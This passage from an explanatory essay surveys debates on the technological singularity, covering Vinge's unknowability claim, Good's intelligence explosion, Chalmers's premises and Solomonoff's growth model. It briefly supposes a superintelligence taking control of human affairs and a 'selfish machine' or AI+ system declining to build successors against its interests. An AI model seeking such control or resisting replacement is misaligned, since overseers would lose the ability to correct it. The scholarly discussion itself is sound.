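Vinge was confident that a singularity would happen if it was possible, because advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a government which bans them only lets someone else get there first. But he thought it might not be possible, and he also described a future without one. If the brain were far more powerful than most researchers thought, engineers might fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers, and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. People would have superb machines, but none would ever "wake up". They would probably call it a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress, much like the future that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

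By 2005 he had shifted the weight to software. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, called this scenario "Legacy Software Forever" and gave it a mock law, "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years or so. Under the counterpoint, the greatest possible effectiveness of software, S, rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

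S = c log₁₀ H,

where c is a constant. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount, c, to the software. Hardware a thousand times better gains 3c, and hardware a million times better gains only 6c. If hardware doubled every eighteen months, it would take about five years to gain each further c, so exponential growth in the machines would yield growth in a straight line in what they could do. Vinge did not put this forward as a true law, and had admitted in 1998 that he had no measure of a software system's effectiveness.

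By itself, the formula doesn't rule out a singularity. In Sandberg's straight-line model, machines that improve steadily still overtake people eventually. Vinge's levelling-off depends on a further step, in which software becomes too poor to support research in physics and materials, so hardware stops improving too. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is set thousands of years after this has happened, when programmers choose between searching ancient code for something useful and writing it again.

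In the same talk, Vinge warned his audience not to trust any single grand projection, including his own. He described the singularity as one of four scenarios, alongside the levelling-off, a collapse in which the world's computer chips fail, and total police surveillance. He considered it the most likely of the non-disastrous scenarios, but not certain.

### The black hole in the metaphor

Two features of a black hole have entered talk about the technological singularity. At the centre is the singularity itself, where general relativity stops giving answers. Around it lies the event horizon, the boundary from inside which no signal, not even light, can get out. For a black hole that doesn't rotate, the horizon is a sphere of radius

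r = 2GM/c²,

where G is the constant of gravitation, M the mass and c here the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, this is about 3 kilometres. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, with some four million times that mass, it is about 12 million kilometres.

The theory still works at the horizon. An astronaut who fell through the horizon of such a large black hole would notice nothing special at that moment, and would reach the singularity within about a minute. Colleagues watching from far away would see the astronaut's clock slow down and its light grow redder and fainter, and would never see the astronaut cross the horizon. They would receive no signals from inside, but they could calculate what was happening there for nearly the whole of that minute, until their equations failed at the very end.

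As an image of the future, the singularity therefore stands for a failure of models, while the horizon stands for a limit on what observers can learn from outside it. The failure affects observers on both sides of the horizon, though a better theory might fix it. Observers outside the horizon can get past its limit by crossing it and looking around.

Vinge uses both images, the centre of a black hole and its event horizon. In 1983 he named the centre but called it "impenetrable", which better describes the view from outside the horizon. In 1993 he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", and a page later he wrote of an opaque wall. His readers have mixed the images further. In 2025 Sam Altman wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, drawing on another property of the horizon, that nobody who crosses it can come back.

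The horizon adds little as an argument about forecasting. No signals reach us from next week either, but people can predict a good deal about it by reasoning from what they know now, just as physicists calculate the inside of a black hole. They would be unable to do this only if their models failed. Neither image captures Vinge's boldest claim, that human beings alive after the singularity would still not understand the world around them. He relies on the examples of the dog and the flatworm to make that claim.

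The physics analogy also led people to suppose that something must become infinite. When Kelly said to Vinge in 1995 that a singularity is the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite, Vinge talked about unknowability and did not correct him. In a 1998 reply to a group of commentators, Vinge wrote that the name's greatest weakness was probably its implication that something is going infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He had wanted to convey a wall, and a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He liked one commentator's alternative, "the transcendence", apart from its religious overtones.

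Vinge repeated the point in his notes for a September 2005 talk, writing that a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity is lost, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. Even the "exponential runaway" of his 1993 essay is consistent with this, since a quantity that grows exponentially is still finite on every date.

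## Does superhuman intelligence make the future unknowable?

Vinge supported his wall across the future with comparisons and with the experience of novelists, but he never set out a full argument for it. Such an argument needs three premises:

1. Superhuman minds will direct events.
2. To predict what a mind will do, one must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
3. Nothing else limits the outcome enough to allow useful predictions.

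If all three premises are true, people today can know nothing useful about the world after superhuman minds arrive. The third is easy to overlook. Even a dull guard can predict that a genius in a locked cell will still be there tomorrow, because the lock will hold whatever the genius thinks.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the novelist David Brin. Vinge replied to them, and anyone could join an email discussion for two weeks in September. Vinge noticed that these commentators more often doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most people he had met before doubted that machines could ever match the human mind.

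### Four strengths of "unknowable"

The physicist Michael Nielsen, one of the thirteen, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that a predictable event need not be certain. Nobody knew for sure who would win the American presidential election of 1996, but the evidence beforehand justified a high probability for Bill Clinton. The word can mean at least four things, which run from weak to strong:

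- People cannot foretell the exact course of events. A casino cannot say where the ball will land, although it knows the odds well enough to count on a profit.
- People cannot give useful odds either. In 1600 everyone knew what a moon was, but a bet on how many moons Jupiter had would have been a pure guess.
- People lack the concepts to describe what will happen. A Roman engineer could not have asked whether his descendants would worry about computer viruses.
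- No inquiry could ever reach the answer, however long people studied and whatever new concepts they developed.

Bostrom thought Vinge was making the last of these claims. He defined unpredictability as a point beyond which "we can predict nothing, except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics", and stressed that on this view the missing knowledge "cannot be had".

Evidence that some things about the future are hard to predict does not establish that the future is unknowable. The question about Jupiter's moons looked unanswerable until Galileo pointed a telescope at the planet in 1610. People can also lack the concepts to answer one question and still be very likely to answer another correctly. A Roman engineer could have predicted with confidence that his descendants would still need to eat. Bostrom gave the example of a universe that superhuman minds have arranged to contain as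 much pleasure as possible. People might predict this outcome and still be unable to imagine what the experiences in it would be like.

### Whether superhuman minds would direct events

Nielsen thought the first premise far from certain. He used the term "dominant AI" for a machine that seizes control of every area that humans care about controlling, and he saw no reason why great intelligence should lead to this. As an example of a highly intelligent person who did not seek political power, he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Superhuman machines might also want things that people do not compete for. Humans and bacteria can each be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on the definition of dominance, and for the most part they do not interfere with each other. In the areas that the machines left alone, human life would remain as predictable as it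 was before.

Two other commentators doubted that superhuman minds could take control easily. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford expected them to depend on the rest of humanity for their physical safety and supplies. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, so it would have to work mostly at the slow pace of human organisations. Vinge disagreed with Benford because he expected such minds to have their own infrastructure soon. He liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that the machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data can move faster. He added that some second-rate and third-rate superhumans might, unfortunately, stay behind with us.

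These doubts weaken the premise, but they do less to show that the future is predictable than they seem to. Superhuman minds could upset human forecasts without ruling people. Humans have never tried to govern the lives of most birds, yet the future of a particular nest may depend on where people build a road. A single superhuman invention that people adopted willingly could disrupt human plans in the same way. The argument therefore still works with the weaker premise that superhuman minds would greatly affect human life, which Nielsen's examples do not rule out.

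### Chess and the prediction of stronger players

Yudkowsky stated the second premise in its boldest form in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He attributed it to Vinge and did not endorse it. In this argument, a person would have to play chess at the level of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to know where it would move. By the same reasoning, the future would be "absolutely unpredictable" once superhuman minds existed.

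Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this reasoning into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions accurately.

The proof applies only to someone who predicts all the decisions. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. Someone who predicts nine moves in ten might still lose every game because of the tenth. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance, and presents his result as a limit on how much better.

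He also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision is intelligent enough to have made it. Yet a clerk who knew nothing about chess could, in principle, work through Deep Blue's program by hand and arrive at its move, given enough time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a clerk who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Yampolskiy cites the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that, for many complex processes, no method of prediction is quicker than running the process. But this is true even of some very simple programs that nobody would call intelligent. Yampolskiy also reports that, for some of these programs, physicists have found ways to predict the large-scale pattern without following the small details.

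A spectator at a chess match can also ask an easier question, which is who will win. Chess players have ratings based on their past results, under a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With equal ratings, E is 0.5 and neither player is favored. A gap of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. A weak player watching such a game may fail to foresee most of the winner's moves and still be almost certain of the result. The result becomes easier to predict as the gap widens, even though the moves become harder to predict.

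Yudkowsky concludes from this that as an agent becomes more intelligent, observers can be less sure of its actions but surer that it will get what it wants. He describes this, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", and contrasts it with the unpredictability of a random number generator. Someone who chooses chess moves by rolling dice is also hard to predict from move to move, but will lose to Deep Blue.

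The second premise is therefore false as it stands, because a weaker mind can predict a stronger one's results. But the spectator has advantages that a forecaster of history would lack. Elo ratings are based on earlier games, whereas there have been no earlier singularities. The spectator can also assume that both players want to win. If a grandmaster had agreed to lose, a prediction based on the ratings would be wrong. And neither player can change the rules of chess, but outside chess a superior mind might succeed by using facts about the world that nobody else has discovered. Yampolskiy quotes the remark that the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, although people in both had the same kind of brain.

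### Goldfish and insects

Vinge also compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that minds do not fall on a single scale where each is incomprehensible to those below it. In his view, a general ability to use language and think abstractly made the great difference in human evolution. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem unable to understand anything abstractly, whereas people have this ability and so should be able to grasp the general nature of far more capable minds, at least slowly.

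He added that a group can often handle what exceeds one person's capacity. In the email discussion by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan made a similar point about the Boeing 747, which companies build and fly even though supposedly no single person fully understands it. Hanson saw no reason why people could not develop any new concepts that superhuman minds required, or learn them from an explanation. He pointed to how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

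Hanson's argument is a good reply to the claim that humans could never understand superhuman minds. It is less useful for forecasting, because a concept that a superhuman teacher could explain in 2100 doesn't help someone making predictions today. A person can also follow an explanation step by step without understanding it, as when someone checks every line of a long proof without seeing why it works. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition that relied on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like.

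The programmer Hal Finney drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with lower animals. Insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world, and he asked how well that model applies to people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom do want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humanity for thousands of years. At the level of detail that matters to an insect, its model of human behaviour works reasonably well. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

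The example is less reassuring for the butterfly, because its instinct to fly away from a large moving shape gives no protection against pesticide or the ploughing of a meadow. Those kill far more butterflies than nets do. Natural selection also produced the instinct over a vast number of generations, as insects that reacted wrongly died, whereas people would have to predict what superhuman minds will do without any earlier attempts to learn from.

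### Predicting an agent in unfamiliar circumstances

People mostly predict one another from past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind worked out how much can be predicted this way. They assume that an agent has an internal model of the world and always picks the option with the best average result according to that model. They also assume that the model is correct about the effects of each option in the setting where observers have watched the agent. The observers must then predict what the agent will choose after the setting changes.

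One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Among its patients so far, A has succeeded in 40% of cases and B in 60%, so it chooses B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure at a good level. Only two in five of the earlier patients had blood pressure at that level. A worked for half of those patients and B for all of them. Nobody has seen how the other three in five would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good, so the AI could estimate A's success rate among the new patients at anything from 20% to 80%, and B's at anything from 40% to 100%.

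Two of the models that the AI might have are these:

| Patients | Success of A | Success of B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, under both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| New patients, under the first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, under the second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models fit everything the observers have seen, so the observers cannot rule out either choice. They could do better if most of the earlier patients had already had good blood pressure, because the two ranges would then be narrower and might not overlap. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable when observers can rule out at least one of its decisions, and strongly predictable when they can rule out all but one.

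The result would hold even if the AI were no more intelligent than its observers. A human doctor with a private theory about blood pressure would be just as hard to predict. The difficulty comes from the unfamiliar circumstances, and a world with superhuman minds would be very unfamiliar. The result therefore supports some of Vinge's pessimism but not his reason for it. It also applies only to what observers can learn from behaviour. Someone who could examine the AI's internal model could work out which treatment it would choose.

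### Limits on what any mind could do

Nielsen's main reply to Vinge concerns the third premise. He called it ridiculous to claim that people could make no useful predictions about a world dominated by machines. They could at least exclude some possibilities, because even the most intelligent mind has to obey the laws of physics. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past, and physicists have good reason to think that both are impossible. The nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is about 4.4 light-years away, so people can predict today that a probe launched from Earth at the start of 2100 will not get there before 2104, even if they know nothing about the superintelligence that launches it.

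Physicists can also discover such limits long before anyone builds the technology those limits affect. In 1982 two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.

Mathematics also sets limits on superhuman intelligence. Nielsen's example is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of an enormous computing circuit from a short description of it. A description of a page or so can specify a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ parts. A machine that worked through a billion billion parts every second would take about 40,000 years, and each doubling of the circuit would double the time. Mathematicians have proved that no program for an ordinary computer can solve every such problem in a time that stays manageable as the descriptions get longer.

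Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. He accepted that Nielsen's examples showed otherwise. He also warned, in his reply to Benford, that some barriers people consider immovable may be misconceptions. This is a fair worry about physics, but not about a mathematical proof. A superintelligence could still avoid the mathematical limit in practice by settling for approximate answers or by never needing to solve the hardest cases.

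The bigger weakness of these limits is that they leave most interesting questions open. We can't infer from the speed of light whether governments or human beings will exist in 2150. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could predict about social, political and economic institutions, which are already hard to forecast in the present world.

### Bostrom's predictions

Bostrom went further and predicted some of what superhuman minds would do. He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the colonised region would be 100 light-years across after a century. Physics permits this, but the prediction also assumes that the superintelligence would want to expand. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations elsewhere might be too strange for us to interact with, which would explain why the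 universe looks empty. Bostrom rejected this explanation because he expected such civilisations to spread. But if they spread, their absence from our part of the galaxy needs another explanation, such as that they are extremely rare.

Bostrom next predicted that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. One might expect them, for instance, to trade when both sides gained. But he suspected that this condition would not hold, because there might be only one superintelligence. The prediction also requires separate agents with fairly steady aims. Vinge imagined minds that copied parts of themselves and merged with one another, and it is unclear what would count as competition between such minds.

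Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that people might predict the outcome from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence. The creators could influence what it valued, and its technology would be powerful enough to make the world conform to those values. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, then work out what the world would become if a superintelligence pursued each of them as far as possible. History would then follow one of a small number of paths, each leading to a different final state.

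If this were right, we would know what a superintelligence wants, and knowing what the stronger player wants is what made the chess result predictable. But the makers would have to know how to give a machine the values they intend. Bostrom recognised that they might fail, and imagined a superintelligence devoted to turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. Yudkowsky was less confident in the same exchange, arguing that the meaning of the terms in a goal imposed by programmers could change as the machine changed. Yampolskiy adds that in difficult cases the makers may know the goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better. Bostrom conceded that even a perfectly clear goal might not make the future much more predictable, since it could be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would best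 achieve it.

Some forecasts about a superhuman intelligence may hold whatever its final goal is. It would need energy and materials whether it wanted to make park benches or cure diseases. Yampolskiy claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will share such intermediate aims. This is more plausible for energy than for any aim that would distinguish a good future from a bad one.

Of these predictions, only the exclusions rest on well-established theory. The predictions of space colonisation, economic rationality and control by the makers each depend on a disputed assumption about what superhuman minds would be like. They still cast doubt on the third premise, because a forecaster who thinks one of those assumptions is probably true can give better odds than a guess.

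### The consequences of believing in the wall

Bostrom also objected that, if the strong claim were true, there would be no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate how anything done now would affect the world afterward. People have a reason to choose one research programme over another only if they expect the results to differ, and someone in total ignorance would expect the same from both.

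This objection shows that nobody can consistently hold the claim and also urge people to prepare. It doesn't show that the claim is false, since a discouraging belief can be true. Someone who accepts the claim can also still have a reason to act. If they are content with life as it is, they might want to prevent or delay an event with completely unknown consequences.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* replies that people can have good reason to act even when they cannot foresee the outcome. In its example, a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but everyone can see the need to act. The example works because people know exactly what a nuclear explosion does and are uncertain only about the timing and details such as how legislators will respond. Bostrom objected to a much stronger kind of unpredictability,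 so the two positions are compatible.

In a passage that Broderick quoted in the exchange, Sandberg complained that many discussions stop when someone says that nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as religious believers may end an argument by invoking "the Will of God". He thought this attitude also made people feel helpless, as though the singularity were destiny. Hanson agreed that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people. He said that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for even attempting an analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

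Vinge made clear that he did not share their attitude. He enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and he wrote that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it.

### Vinge's milder claim

By the end of the exchange, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He left open what the world would be like afterwards. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he told Hanson that a more level-headed view had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

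On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being's. People are unaware of most of what goes on in their own heads, yet they constantly rely on it. A superhuman mind might be similar, with a vastly larger and more capable unconscious. Vinge described it as a creature much like a human but with extraordinarily good intuition. People might then understand what such a creature was trying to do, as a spectator knows that Deep Blue is trying to win, but have no idea how it arrived at its decisions.

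Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and found the milder wording hard to object to. He thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that if their descendants survived and kept improving their technology for a billion years, the result would be very hard to envision now. Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson doubted that intelligent machines could improve themselves that quickly, which is a separate question from whether anyone could understand the result.

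The evidence supports the milder claim. If superhuman minds shape events, people will be unable to predict exactly what happens, and they will probably be wrong about anything that depends on what those minds want or on undiscovered facts. They may also need new concepts. But the three premises give no reason to think that inquiry could never make progress, because the second is false as stated and the third is doubtful.

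### Unpredictability without superintelligence

Two much older arguments hold that the future is unpredictable even without superhuman minds. The philosopher Karl Popper gave one in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge.

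Popper's reasoning resembles Yampolskiy's proof. In both, an accurate prediction would give the predictor knowledge or intelligence it is supposed to lack. Yampolskiy compares a person to a more intelligent mind, while Popper compares people today to people in the future, who may be no more intelligent. Popper also applied his conclusion to calculating machines, which he thought could no more predict their own future results than a human scientist could. By this reasoning, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries.

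But Popper allowed that some prediction was possible. An economist, for example, could predict what would happen under particular conditions. His argument also doesn't identify a date after which the future becomes unknowable, since it was as true in 1700 as it is now. It does suggest how superhuman minds could make prediction harder. If they packed a century of discoveries into ten years, forecasts that would otherwise have stayed useful for fifty years might last only five.

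In an 1873 essay quoted by Transpolitica, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell identified another source of unpredictability. He argued that prediction becomes impossible at "singular points", where influences too small for any finite being to take account of can have enormous results. His examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside, "the little spark which kindles the great forest", and the little word that starts a war. Maxwell was applying the word "singular" to human affairs 85 years before Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, although he meant something that happens all the time.

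A simple formula shows how stubborn this limit is. Suppose that a small error in measuring the present leads to an error in the forecast that doubles every d days. If the first error is δ, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, then the forecast is useful for

T = d log₂(Δ/δ) days.

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments that are a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. Instruments that are a million times as accurate extend it by about 40. A superintelligence with far better instruments than ours would therefore gain little foresight about anything that behaves this way. It might instead be able to control some outcomes that it could not predict, as someone strong enough could push Maxwell's rock into a chosen valley without predicting which way it would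 otherwise fall.

Popper and Maxwell describe limits that apply to every finite mind and that people have always lived with. Vinge's claim instead concerns a gap between human and superhuman minds.

### A horizon that recedes

The futurist Alexander Chislenko argued in the exchange that predictability depends on the observer, and that for most people the singularity had already arrived. They had no working model of how technology and society were developing together, so the future would remain about as confusing to them as before and would only change faster. But large research organisations might come to predict the whole system better than anyone had before. Chislenko preferred the phrase "concept horizon" because a horizon implies an observer and has no fixed place.

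Michael Lorrey developed the same idea in the discussion by Finney and colleagues. As people approached the singularity, they would become more intelligent and so be able to imagine what lay further ahead. The horizon would therefore keep moving away, as it does from a ship, and nobody would ever reach it. People who learned more slowly would find those ahead of them incomprehensible.

Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would experience the change as a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, people have adapted to earlier changes in technology through the ordinary flexibility of the human mind, and he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, the image of a horizon implies that the traveller remains the same person. Vinge compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, and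 he did not think "horizon" was the right word for that difference, even though one could call the child an enhanced embryo.

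## Good: the intelligence explosion

Vinge and Hanson finished their exchange disagreeing about how fast intelligent machines could improve themselves. Vinge had taken the idea of such machines from I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on code-breaking during the Second World War. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has four steps:

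1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

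The second step follows from the definition, but the third needs further support, which Chalmers supplies. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, then a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on. But the definition doesn't settle how much better each machine will be. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, the next designs one that is 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine then surpasses its maker, but none is more than about 21% better than the original.

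Good had been working towards this argument since at least 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* that he expected an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Good thought that whether this led to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

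Good suggested a route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years went into the human form. The main problem might therefore be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In a note he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which doesn't require anything to become infinite.

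Good also considered how the process might fail. Machine intelligence might reach a limit, in which case he suggested that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it. A selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

Good's condition that the machine be docile presupposes that people might control it. In 1962 he wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He evidently thought such a machine both necessary and dangerous. But a machine that truthfully explains how to control it is already cooperating, so its makers still have to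 work out how to build a cooperative machine.

Good's idea defines a singularity by a process in which machines design better machines. This is the moderate sense of the word that Chalmers prefers. Good did not claim that the future after it is unknowable. If engineers built one superhuman machine and neither they nor it could ever improve the design, Vinge's trigger would have occurred without Good's explosion.

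### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and he uses "AI+" and "AI++" for the two higher levels described earlier. Each premise carries the qualification "absent defeaters":

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
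3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

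He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Programs and learning algorithms are usually easy to improve, so an AI built with them would soon lead to a better one. A more accurate copy of a brain, however, is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks copied brains running on fast hardware would at least help find a method that can be improved.

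Chalmers supports the third premise with Good's reasoning and what he calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough, so the thesis has to hold only over that range. This doesn't show how long each generation would take. To conclude that AI++ would come soon, Chalmers adds the assumption that these machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

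Some readers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that one can multiply by 1.1. Chalmers replies that the argument can use any ability that helps a system create others with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible example, since better programmers might write programs that are better still at programming. Other abilities would explode only if they increased along with the self-improving one. He finds such a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

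Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle within the process itself, but he considers a lack of motivation more likely to prevent an explosion. People might decide to stop, or AI+ systems, like Good's selfish machine, might see that creating successors is against their interests.

### Solomonoff's model

Machines might also become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves machines running on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 4 years, by which time speed has become infinite.

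The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a more careful version. Let C be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with C = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. Then

C′ = Rx and (ln x)′ = AC,

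where the dash means the rate of change per year. The first equation describes money buying machines that join the community. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing becomes cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. In 1985 the computing power per dollar was doubling about every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

The second equation can also be written x′ = ACx. Multiplying by R and replacing Rx with C′ gives Rx′ = ACC′, and adding up both sides from the start gives R(x − 1) = A(C² − 1)/2. Since C′ = Rx,

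C′ = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

The important part is C². Once C is large, doubling it makes it grow four times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. As in Yudkowsky's example, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When R is greater than A/2, that time is

T = 2 arctan(b)/(Ab), with b = √(2R/A − 1).

When R is smaller, the formula becomes T = 2 artanh(a)/(Aa), with a = √(1 − 2R/A). The results are:

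| Spending, R | Years until C is infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 |

Solomonoff published figures of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, which are slightly too high, and Sandberg repeats them. Spending one-hundredth as much delays the infinity by only about 17 years.

R = 1 means that, at the starting price, one year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff thought R = 0.1 realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so the 10,000 machines needed to match the community would cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025, when the model starts with spending of $10 million a year. The community doubles after 5.3 years and reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years and a hundred times after 10.9, about six weeks before the formula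 reaches infinity.

Solomonoff did not expect the infinity to happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He thought even that growth might bring as much new science and technology in one year as the previous century had produced, from relativity and the motor car to lasers and digital computers. But his view of life after the explosion was almost the opposite of Vinge's wall, because he hoped the machines could explain each new technology to people and expected them to predict the effects of social policies much better than anyone had before.

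The infinity depends on two assumptions, one of which is the feedback from C to the price of computing. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every four years regardless of the community's size, C would be only 4.3 after eleven years at R = 0.1 and would never become infinite.

The other assumption is that improving computers never gets harder. If instead each doubling of x takes twice as much research as the one before, the second equation becomes (ln x)′ = AC/x, or x′ = AC. Together with C′ = Rx, this gives ordinary exponential growth, which settles at a rate of √(AR), or about 13% a year for R = 0.1. After eleven years C is 3.8. The feedback still operates, but the increasing difficulty of the research cancels the acceleration.

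### When a feedback loop runs away

The same comparison can be made for any machine that does the research needed to improve itself. Let its research speed be proportional to its ability, and suppose that the first doubling of its ability takes one year. What happens next depends on how much more research each doubling needs than the one before:

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Years taken by successive doublings | Result |
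|---|---|---|
| The same | 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | Infinite after 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 1, 0.75, 0.56, … | Infinite after 4 years |
| Twice as much | 1, 1, 1, … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times as much | 1, 1.5, 2.25, … | Growth that keeps slowing down |

A runaway therefore requires each gain in ability to speed up research by more than it adds to the difficulty of the next gain. This can happen despite diminishing returns. In the second row, each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last, and growth still accelerates. As with Solomonoff's infinities, some limit would intervene before ability became infinite, but ability might increase enormously first.

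### Hanson and More

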